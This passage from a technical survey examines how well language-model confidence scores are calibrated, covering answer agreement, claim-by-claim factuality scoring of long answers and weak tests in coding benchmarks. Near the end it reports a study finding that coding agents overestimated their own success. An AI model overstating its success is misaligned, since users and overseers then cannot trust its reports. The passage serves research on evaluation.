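Another version in the appendix leaves out response $i$, but the scores described there range from 0.1 to 1.0, which fits the formula above. A response with no readable number gets 0. For SciBench, where answers have units, Llama 3.3 70B judged which answers were equivalent.

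This was the only one of the four methods that Müller and colleagues found well calibrated, and the result held across model families and datasets. On GPQA and SciBench, the models' answers varied more from one response to the next, so confidence was lower on these harder questions.

This is probably because the other three methods score a single response after the model has settled on an answer, while repeated attempts show whether the model would reach that answer again. Müller and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but don't claim to have shown it.

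They summarize the result mainly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the bins of each calibration plot. Every non-empty bin counts equally, so a bin with three responses affects the correlation as much as one with three thousand.

For multiple-choice questions, part of this correlation is also automatic. Each verdict is yes or no, so a seven-to-three split puts seven responses in the 0.7 bin and three in the 0.3 bin. If the majority is correct in 90% of such splits, accuracy is 0.9 in the upper bin and 0.1 in the lower one. A five-to-five split always contains five correct verdicts, so the 0.5 bin is perfectly calibrated for any model.

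Now take a model whose majority verdict is right 90% of the time, however its responses split. A narrow majority is then as trustworthy as a unanimous one, so the amount of agreement is useless for deciding which majority verdicts to trust. The bins still look informative:

| Confidence | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The correlation across these ten bins is 0.90. The calibration plots are better evidence than the correlation, because nothing forces the accuracy in the 0.8 bin to be 0.8.

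### Why training might produce calibrated agreement

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers a theory of when agreement among responses should be calibrated. Like semantic entropy, its method groups responses by meaning, so every wording of "Paris" counts as the same answer. Confidence is the share of responses that give the most common answer, and the label records whether that answer is right.

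Suppose a model is not calibrated, so that on some group of questions, 70% of its responses give its most common answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining minimizes the log loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the model could lower its loss by moving some probability away from that answer. If this change were easy to learn, training would probably have made it already. A model with no such easy improvements left is calibrated.

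Whether the change is easy depends on the question. The model writes one token at a time, so it would have to start lowering the probability of every "Paris" answer from the first token, before the wording is determined. To do that, it must predict from the question alone that 70% of its answers will be "Paris", whether or not "Paris" is correct. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but usually not for a long maths problem, because the model has to work through the steps to reach an answer.

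The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left, and that a model that can predict its own answers throughout a response needs only a small addition to make the change. It assumes that training finds all easy improvements, which earlier theory partly supports.

The theory doesn't guarantee calibration for models trained in other ways. Reinforcement learning and DPO don't minimize the log loss, so they may break calibration, though not necessarily. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. By the paper's reasoning, we wouldn't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because that test collects popular misconceptions.

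The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses per question from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level maths problems. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths questions only, step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Style of response | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
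|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Word, phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Step by step | No | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Word, phrase or sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, typically overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Step by step | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Size made no clear difference to calibration for base models that answered directly. Even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they were often wrong.

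To test the proposed cause, a further experiment gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, the final answers that the original model would reach. The original model was well calibrated where this was easy but poorly calibrated where it was hard, which was mostly for step-by-step responses. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from one model family and one dataset.

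### A weak plurality that is nearly always right

According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident because the most common answer was almost always right but won by a small margin.

Suppose a model works through a problem ten times. Six responses reach the right answer, 45. The other four make mistakes at different steps and end with 40, 44, 54 and 450. The most common answer is therefore 45, with a confidence of 0.6. If every problem in a test goes like this, the most common answer is always right, and the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points.

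The picture changes if every response counts, as in the experiment by Müller and colleagues. Six responses have a confidence of 0.6 and are all right. Four have a confidence of 0.1, because each stands alone, and are all wrong. The ECE is then

$$0.6 \times |1 - 0.6| + 0.4 \times |0 - 0.1| = 0.28$$

However, the correlation between confidence and accuracy is 1, because there are only two bins and the one with higher confidence has higher accuracy. Using more bins doesn't remove the problem. If answers at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 confidence are right 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the time, the correlation is still 1, although confidence is at least 20 points too low in every bin.

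### Does reasoning break calibration or not?

Müller and colleagues conclude that agreement remains calibrated through long reasoning, even in models that have gone through post-training. They present this as an extension of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which they describe as limited to short, single-hop answers. But that work did include step-by-step maths, and calibration was poor there. The two studies differ in almost every other respect too:

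| | Müller and colleagues | *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with long reasoning | Single options, arithmetic, science problems | School and competition maths |
| Models | Instruction-tuned and reasoning | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Responses per prompt | 10 | 50 |
| What gets a score | Every response | The most common answer |
| Main measure | Calibration plots and correlation | A smoothed version of ECE |

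Müller and colleagues tested no base models in this experiment, so the results for base models don't conflict. Both studies had instruction-tuned models reason about GSM8K problems, and the earlier study found those models underconfident. A model like the one that reaches 45 six times out of ten would show both underconfidence and a high correlation.

Overconfidence on harder problems is more difficult to reconcile. On GPQA, scoring one option at a time can hide up to half of it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured agreement on GPQA by question and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 89% of the time on average, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time, giving an ECE of 0.41. If each option were scored separately, with the same accuracy and one accepted option per question, 74% of its verdicts would be right, and the same level of agreement would look much better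 calibrated.

This can't explain the difference on SciBench, which asks for numbers. That difference may come from the models or the problems. Müller and colleagues have released their confidence scores, so other researchers could check how often the most common answer was right at each level of agreement.

It is also hard to measure how much reasoning itself contributes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that reasoning models also differ from other models in their training data, post-training, tokenizer and size. Comparing the two kinds therefore can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* avoids this problem by comparing each base model's answers to the same maths questions with and without written steps. This comparison is the clearest evidence that writing out the steps can disturb calibration by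 agreement.

The timing of the measurement also matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that a model's confidence can be useful before it starts reasoning and unreliable after it finishes, or the reverse, depending on how developers trained it. None of these studies can therefore support or refute a claim as broad as "reasoning models are calibrated".

### Agreement in commercial models

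Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, applied the same idea to five commercial models. Their measure, Sem-ECE, groups answers by meaning and calculates expected calibration error (ECE) using the agreement between answers as the confidence score.

They also correct an upward bias that affects every method of this kind. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. In ten samples, one answer will usually appear more often by chance, and the larger share averages 0.62. With 50 samples, it still averages 0.56. To remove the bias, they split the samples, choose the most common answer in one half and measure its share in the other, which averages exactly 0.5.

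The researchers sampled 50 answers per question and compared both versions with stated confidence. PopQA, one of the three tests, contains questions about little-known people and things. The table compares the ECE of the split-sample version with that of stated confidence.

| Model | SimpleQA: agreement | Stated | Humanity's Last Exam: agreement | Stated | PopQA: agreement | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
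| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Agreement beat stated confidence in 12 of the 15 cases but was poorly calibrated in all 15. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer made up about 84% of its repeated answers on average, while its accuracy was 48%. Stated confidence was closer to accuracy here because Claude expressed more doubt than its repeated answers suggested.

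These results fit the theory about training better than they fit the optimistic conclusion of Müller and colleagues. Base models that answered SimpleQA questions directly were well calibrated, but these five commercial models, which have all been post-trained, were not. The tests are also deliberately hard. No model got more than 21% right on Humanity's Last Exam, so any model that tends to repeat its answers will look overconfident.

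Splitting the samples lowered the ECE in all 15 cases, but by less than 0.02. Part of that drop would appear even if the split-sample estimate were no more accurate, because splitting lowers the measured confidence, which reduces the ECE of any overconfident model. Wang and colleagues show that when the top two answers to a question are moderately close, the split version gives a lower ECE that is further from the true value. The choice between the two versions therefore matters much less than whether agreement tracks correctness.

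### The same mistake every time

Müller and colleagues list three conditions under which answer consistency fails:

- **Errors in grouping.** The program may split equivalent answers or merge different ones, as when a script reads "2.000" as 2.
- **Ambiguous questions.** If five responses date Armstrong's first step to 20 July and five to 21 July, each date gets a confidence of 0.5, although both are right in some time zone.
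- **Shared errors.** A model may make the same mistake in every response, which gives a wrong answer a confidence of 1.

They saw no sign that any of the three was widespread in their tests. Shared errors are the most serious for users because they look exactly like reliable answers.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, counted such errors in a small study. Four models each answered 130 prompts, giving 520 model-prompt pairs with five answers per pair. The tasks were school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as avoiding digits.

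| Five responses | Cases | Majority answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement was a strong warning sign, but 40 of the 101 errors came with perfect agreement. A system that sent only disputed answers to a person would have missed those 40.

Some of these may not have been fixed beliefs. A model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time will give it five times in a row with a probability of

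$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

With fifteen samples, the probability falls to about 0.04. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) therefore uses a stricter definition, counting an error as self-consistent only if fifteen random samples and the model's most likely response all have the same wrong meaning. More sampling can expose an error that the model makes 80% of the time, but not one that it makes every time. Changing the prompt may not help much, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that such errors often recur across prompts.

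### Checking a conclusion and checking an answer

A right conclusion can rest on bad reasoning, as in the reply that 91 is not prime "because it is divisible by 3". If a model gave this reply in all ten responses, the answer would have a confidence of 1 and be labelled "right", so the test would record a perfect success.

Unsound reasoning behind a correct conclusion matters whenever people use the explanation as well as the result. Suppose 90% of a model's conclusions are right, but a third of those rest on unsound steps. Only 60% of its responses are right as a whole, so a confidence of 0.9 is calibrated for the conclusion but 30 points too high for the full response. Tests that check only an option or a number don't measure this gap. Judging options one at a time makes it even easier to be right for bad reasons, because when one of four options is correct, rejecting an option is right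 three times out of four.

It is also unclear how to apply answer consistency when there is no short conclusion. Müller and colleagues warn that grouping becomes difficult for open-ended answers, and limit their claims to structured tasks. Ten 150-word accounts of the first Moon landing might all tell the same story with different details, and three might wrongly say that the astronauts spent five hours outside. A strict grouping would treat every account as different and give each a confidence of 0.1, while a loose one would put them all together and give each a confidence of 1. Neither number estimates the probability that a given account is correct or helps a reader find the false sentence.

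## Scoring a long answer claim by claim

If a long answer makes 30 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

A confidence of 21% would be calibrated for the answer as a whole, but it wouldn't help a reader much, because on average only 1.5 of the 30 claims are false and the score doesn't show which ones.

Claims in one text aren't independent either, because a model writes each sentence to fit what it has already written. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then made up a whole biography to match. Errors therefore tend to cluster in the same answers, and the real share of error-free answers can be much higher than 21%.

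### Eight claims about an astronaut

Suppose a model writes this short biography:

> Michael Collins was an American astronaut, born in Rome in 1930. He first went into space on Gemini 8. During Apollo 11 he stayed in lunar orbit, and if the lunar module had been unable to take off, he would have returned to Earth alone. He later directed the National Air and Space Museum.

To score the biography, a language model splits it into atomic claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. A program then looks for evidence, and a second model labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Suppose the tester gets the confidence scores by sampling ten more biographies from the model that wrote the first and counting how many support each claim.

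| Claim about Michael Collins | True? | Support in ten other biographies |
|---|---|---|
| He was American | yes | 10 |
| He was an astronaut | yes | 10 |
| He was born in Rome | yes | 7 |
| He was born in 1930 | yes | 9 |
| He first went into space on Gemini 8 | no (Gemini 10) | 3 |
| He stayed in lunar orbit during Apollo 11 | yes | 10 |
| He would have returned alone if the lunar module had been unable to take off | yes | 1 |
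| He directed the National Air and Space Museum | yes | 6 |

Averaging the support gives the biography a confidence of 0.70, while 7 of 8 claims, or 0.875, are true.

Every step of this procedure can go wrong. Splitting can drop a condition, which would turn the seventh claim into "Michael Collins returned to Earth alone", a false claim from a true sentence. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in medical answers, where one split turned advice that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon" into the claim "The tests are rare".

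*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the number of claims also affects the score. For the same biography, adding "He was an American astronaut" to the first two claims raises the share of true claims from 7/8 to 8/9. Splitting the false claim into "He flew on Gemini 8" and "Gemini 8 was his first flight" instead lowers the share from 7/8 to 7/9.

Rewriting has to replace "he" with a name, but "Michael Collins" is also the name of an Irish revolutionary leader born in County Cork in 1890. If the program finds his article instead, it will reject the true claims about Rome and 1930. Even the right article may omit a true fact, so a claim labeled "unsupported" is not always false. Search results can also show too little of a page, so FaStFact, a grading method described in *ElementCheck* (2026), collects longer passages. The model that labels the claims may also mislabel one even when the evidence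 is good.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this procedure popular. It splits biographies into atomic claims, checks them against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Amatya, Setty and colleagues note in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) that FActScore's splitting method is specific to biographies.

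In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, together with a grader called SAFE. SAFE rewrites vague references, removes claims that are irrelevant to the question and checks the rest with web searches. VeriScore, also from 2024, argued that this relevance check threw out many claims that needed checking. It uses the surrounding sentences to extract claims, and extracts only those that evidence could verify. VeriFastScore (2025) trains one model to split an answer into claims and label them in a single call.

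### The same answers, from 32% to 95%

Huang and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on 300 medical answers. A language model had written these answers by expanding doctors' Reddit replies, explaining terms and adding sympathy without changing the advice. The researchers split the answers into claims in three ways, including their own MedScore method, and checked the claims in four ways. The table shows the average share of claims that passed.

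| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Checked by GPT-4o from memory | By OpenBioLLM from memory | Against the doctor's reply | Against medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

A model with an average confidence of 0.80 in its claims would look overconfident by 48 percentage points under one combination and underconfident by 15 under another.

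The largest gaps come from claims that nobody can check, such as "I spoke to your doctor". FActScore's method produced many of these. GPT-4o usually rejected them, while OpenBioLLM, a model trained for medicine, usually accepted them. When claims were checked against the medical literature, true ones failed mainly because the search found no relevant passage. VeriScore, by contrast, found no claims in 15% of the answers, and the averages leave those answers out.

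It is harder to tell which split is best. Two annotators judged the quality of the claims by hand, but for only three answers, and the researchers had designed one of the competing methods themselves. They recommend reporting several scores instead of one.

Amatya and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared five ways of training models to be more factual. Changing the evidence, the model that labels the claims, or the target number of claims affected the results more than any of the training methods did.

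### Omissions and safe statements

The share of true claims, also called precision, doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. "Michael Collins was an American astronaut" makes two true claims and scores 100%, which is higher than the full biography's score. This can be dangerous in medicine, where an answer can score 100% while omitting a warning the patient needs. Huang and colleagues say their approach cannot measure omissions.

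The usual remedy is to add a measure of quantity. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then for a target of $K$ claims

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

With $K = 8$, the full biography scores 0.875 and the two-claim answer only 0.40. But these scores depend heavily on $K$. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.89 with $K = 20$ and 0.32 with $K = 100$. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one common choice of $K$, the median number of supported claims in all the models' answers on the same kind of topic.

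$R_K$ is called recall, but it only counts supported claims, without checking them against a list of facts that belong in the answer. Seven trivial claims, such as "Michael Collins had a mother", would earn the same recall as the seven true claims in the biography. Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers. A model they had trained with a reward for supported claims included irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore has GPT-4o judge how helpful the answers are, in addition to reporting precision and the number of supported claims.

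Trivial claims make confidence scores look better as well. Take 100 substantial claims, all with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are true. ECE is 0.20 and AUROC is 0.50. Now add 100 obvious truths with a confidence of 1. ECE halves to 0.10, and AUROC rises to

$$\frac{70 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 1}{170} \approx 0.79$$

The scores are still useless for finding the 30 errors. Omissions affect neither metric, because a claim the model never made has no confidence score.

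### Where a claim's confidence comes from

The simplest approach is the one in the Collins example, which counts how many other sampled responses support the claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, write it as

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

Here $m$ is the number of other responses, and $p_e(y_j, s)$ is the probability that response $y_j$ implies claim $s$, as estimated by a small language-inference model. A more elaborate version collects the claims from all the responses and links each claim to every response that supports it. A claim gets a high score if it is central in this network.

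Both versions penalize true details that the model rarely mentions. The claim that Collins would have returned alone gets only 0.1, although none of the other biographies need contradict it. An obvious correction is to ignore responses that don't mention the subject:

$$c(s) = \frac{\text{supporting}}{\text{supporting} + \text{contradicting}}$$

This would raise the claim's confidence to 1. However, *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested the correction and found that it made the scores much worse. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.64 and ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.37. Invented details may be the reason. If a model makes up a prize in one biography, the other biographies probably won't mention it, so they won't contradict it either.

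A second approach turns the claim into a question and asks the model several times in a new session, so the answers don't depend on the rest of the biography. Bouchard and colleagues compare these answers only with one another, not with the original claim. If the model answers "Gemini 10" every time it is asked about Collins's first spaceflight, the false claim about Gemini 8 still gets a confidence of 1.

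Testers can use token probabilities without generating extra responses, but they have to find the tokens that belong to each claim. For example, the claim "Michael Collins was born in 1930" rewords the original answer, where only "born in" and "1930" appear in the relevant place. The probabilities also depend on everything the model wrote earlier, so after choosing the wrong profession, it may give high probabilities to false details that are consistent with that mistake.

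Finally, a tester can show the model each claim and ask how likely it is to be true, or use P(True).

### Comparing the methods

Bouchard and colleagues tested most of these approaches on five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. The models wrote 500 biographies from the FActScore set and answered 400 new questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each question, the researchers sampled ten more responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the responses into claims and labelled each claim by comparing it with the relevant Wikipedia article. The researchers left out subjective claims.

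The table shows claim-level AUROC averaged over the five models, using the best variant of each method for each model.

| Confidence method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support in other responses | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Position in the network of claims | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Agreement among answers to a question | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The network did no better than counting support, and it requires the model to split and merge the claims from every sampled response. Sampling more than five responses typically raised AUROC by less than 0.01.

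Questions did badly partly because many single claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that knows this may give a different correct answer each time it is asked her profession. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but contains the answer. A question about the whole list of professions would work better, which suggests that the smallest claims are not always the best unit to score.

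None of the methods was well calibrated. On biographies, support in other responses had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15. PageRank, one of the network measures, had an ECE of 0.63 to 0.78, although its AUROC was respectable at 0.69 to 0.77. PageRank divides a total among all the claims and responses, so each score is close to zero and the ECE is almost the same as the share of claims that are true.

Even so, a good ranking is enough to remove doubtful claims. Dropping the lower-confidence half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. But this filter also removes more than a third of the true claims. Out of 100 claims, 72 were true before filtering, and about 45 of the 50 that remain are true.

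Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the claim scores to get one score per response, and compared it with the share of true claims. On biographies, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.73 when claims were scored by their support in other responses. Using the lowest claim score instead of the average generally lowered correlations by 0.10 to 0.17, which is unsurprising because the share of true claims is itself an average. The lowest score might better predict whether a response is free of errors, but they did not test this.

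### Asking about each claim

Fan and colleagues use questions to catch invented biographies like the one described earlier, where the false claims support one another. Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ), starts with how well other responses support each claim. The model then writes up to three questions about each claim, answers each question three times without seeing the original text, and estimates how far the answers contradict that claim and earlier ones. A contradiction also counts against later claims, but less so the further away they are.

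They tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics. GPT-4o labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table shows average AUROC. The averages for the two token-based scores cover only the five open models.

| Confidence method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Position in the network of claims | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Support in other responses | 0.83 | 0.72 |
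| Entropy of the answers to the questions | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens | 0.62 | 0.55 |

This is a fairer test of CCP than the one by Müller and colleagues, but CCP still did little better than chance on LongFact. The entropy of the answers was also weak on its own, which agrees with what Bouchard and colleagues found. Questions seem more useful when their answers are compared with the original claims and combined with support in other responses.

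IUQ's gain is small given the extra tokens it uses. It leads the next best method by about two points on average, with only 50 topics per set, and uses about 47% more tokens than the network method. It had no lead on GPT-4o's biographies. The printed formula also probably contains a misprint. It multiplies support by the accumulated contradiction, so a claim with full support and no contradiction scores 0, the same as a claim with no support. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code.

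Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, asked whether methods built for short answers can score claims. They tried three ways of applying them:

- They treated the claim as the response to the original request, such as "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue".
- They wrote a question about the claim and treated the claim as its answer.
- They wrote a question, had the model answer it again, and scored the new answer. If it didn't match the claim, the claim got the highest possible uncertainty.

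The third way generally worked best and the first worst. This makes sense for probability-based methods, because a single sentence is an unlikely reply to a request for a biography, whether or not the sentence is true. The third way also avoids the Gemini problem, since the answer "Gemini 10" would count against the claim. Asking five questions per claim and averaging the results nearly always helped.

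These tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, with 50 questions each from the FActScore biographies and LongFact. SAFE labelled the claims using GPT-4o mini and Google Search. Even with the best approach, the methods ranked claims noticeably worse than they ranked short answers to trivia questions. They also did worse on LongFact than on biographies, as in the IUQ experiments.

### Labels from other models

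All of these comparisons depend on labels from language models. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel samples of 400 claims from each of four models, and its labels matched those from Gemini 2.5 Flash on 89% to 92% of them. For whole sentences, the labels matched only 82% to 85% of the time, probably because one sentence can contain both true and false claims. Two of the researchers also checked by hand how the responses had been split into claims. Of 410 claims, one misstated the response and 13 needed more context.

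However, both models compared the claims with the same Wikipedia articles, so both could reject a true detail that the article omits. Such details are probably also rare in other sampled responses, which gives them low confidence. Obscure true claims could therefore be both marked wrong and given low confidence, which would make support in other responses look like a better predictor of correctness than it is. A person with access to more sources could test this by checking the claims the models rejected.

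### Why single claims look worse calibrated

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares calibration for individual claims with calibration for whole responses. It covers seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and three sets of questions: biographies, LongFact and WildHallu, whose questions are about things that came up in real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o labelled the claims using evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search.

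Models that looked well calibrated for whole responses were less well calibrated for single claims. One method based its confidence in a claim on the claim's support in other responses. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, the method's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 for single claims and 0.056 for whole responses. The confidence in a response was the average confidence in its claims, which was compared with the share of those claims that were true.

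Averaging alone produces part of this difference, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose every response has ten claims, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.5, and 70% of each kind are true across all responses. Both confidence levels are off by 0.2, so ECE for claims is 0.20. But the average confidence in each response is 0.7, which matches the average share of true claims, so ECE for whole responses is zero. Good calibration for whole responses doesn't help a reader decide which sentence to check.

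The best method also depended on the questions. The table shows claim-level results for Llama 3 8B.

| | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in other responses: ECE | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Model's own rating from 0 to 10: ECE | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Support in other responses: AUROC | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Model's own rating: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Ratings were better calibrated than support on two of the three sets but worse at ranking on all three. Larger models gave better ratings. On biographies, the ECE of the ratings fell from 0.27 with Llama 3 8B to 0.11 with Llama 3 70B, while the ECE of support stayed at 0.10. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. With one of the formulas tested, ECE on the 8B model's biographies fell to 0.04 and AUROC rose to 0.85, though the formula needed labelled examples to set its weights.

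Confidence also changed with a claim's position in the text. When models judged their own claims, they became less confident towards the end, while support from other sampled responses was lowest in the middle. The researchers suggest that biographies tend to open and close with general statements that most samples share, such as that someone is famous, with the specific facts in between.

### Carrying confidence over from short answers

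Labelling short answers takes much less work than checking claims, so it would be useful to train a confidence score on short answers and apply it to long texts. Bakman and colleagues included two such methods. LARS is a small neural network that reads the question, the answer and its token probabilities, and was trained on 18,000 labelled answers to trivia, search-engine and arithmetic questions. SAPLMA predicts correctness from a model's internal activations, and was trained on 13,000 trivia and arithmetic answers. Turning a claim into a short question gives these methods the kind of input they were trained on. The weaker results on long texts are a reason for caution, but the researchers discuss the methods there as a group, without separating out the trained ones.

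Their tests on short answers show that a threshold can transfer badly to new kinds of question. They set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers on one set of questions, then measured how far the share caught on another set was from that target. For LARS with GPT-4o mini, a threshold set on trivia questions was off by an average of 5 percentage points on other trivia questions and 40 points on arithmetic, even though LARS was trained on both kinds of question. Thresholds for semantic entropy, which needs no training, were never off by more than about 7 points in the same tests.

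Bouchard and colleagues report that thresholds set on long answers transfer better. Moving a threshold between biographies and the science and geography questions lowered F1 by at most 0.028 for claim-level scores. But about 70% of the claims in that test were true, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of 0.81 on the biographies and 0.85 on the other questions. The thresholds scored between 0.81 and 0.85. Because even a good threshold barely changes F1, the test can't show much about transfer. Someone who plans to use a score trained on short answers to assess long texts would learn more from labelling a sample of claims from those texts and measuring calibration on them.

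## Long outputs that can be checked exactly

The tests of claim-level confidence used labels from language models, so a weak result could come from the scores or from the labels. Some long outputs avoid this problem because a program can check them. Length and checkability are separate properties:

| | A program can check it | People may disagree about it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The year of the first Moon landing | Whether the Apollo programme was worth its cost, yes or no |
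| Long | A table of the squares of all numbers from 1 to 500 | An essay on why the Apollo programme ended |

A program can check the 500 squares in a fraction of a second, while no amount of research will settle the yes-or-no question. Essays are both longer than trivia answers and harder to label reliably, so comparing the two can't show whether confidence scores do worse because a text is long or because its labels are unreliable. Tests on long outputs with exact labels can separate these causes, and Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend exactly checkable tasks for testing uncertainty methods.

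### Running the code

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Two correct programs can both pass even if their code looks completely different, so tests avoid the problem that paraphrases cause for word matching.

But a test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from a Python package that fits curves to data. A model wrote a patch to fix how the package handled missing values. The patch was incorrect, but it passed because the test only tried data points where both coordinates were missing.

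*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects figures on how often this happens. One study took 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote new tests to catch plausible but wrong patches. These rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or 20%. The problem is smaller where the original tests are strong. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a closer check of 216 passing patches rejected only four.

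Tests can also reject correct code, for example by requiring a particular error message that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete solutions pass.

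Running more code doesn't always settle what is correct. In the study of 877 patches, the researchers also looked for inputs on which a patch and the developers' solution behaved differently. They inspected by hand 77 of the patches with such differences, and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do in that case.

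*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that three coding agents with success rates of 22% to 35% all overestimated their success. Flawed tests, like other grading errors, can exaggerate or hide such overconfidence.

Ranking programs by confidence is also difficult when tests determine which ones are correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) computed 17 uncertainty scores for programs by four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best score for each model and test set had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. In one example, a correct program compares all pairs of elements in a list and a wrong one compares only neighbours, but their average token probabilities are about the same. Each token in the wrong program is a likely continuation, and the mistake is in what the whole program does.

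### Checking a proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, however long, the formal statement is proved. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

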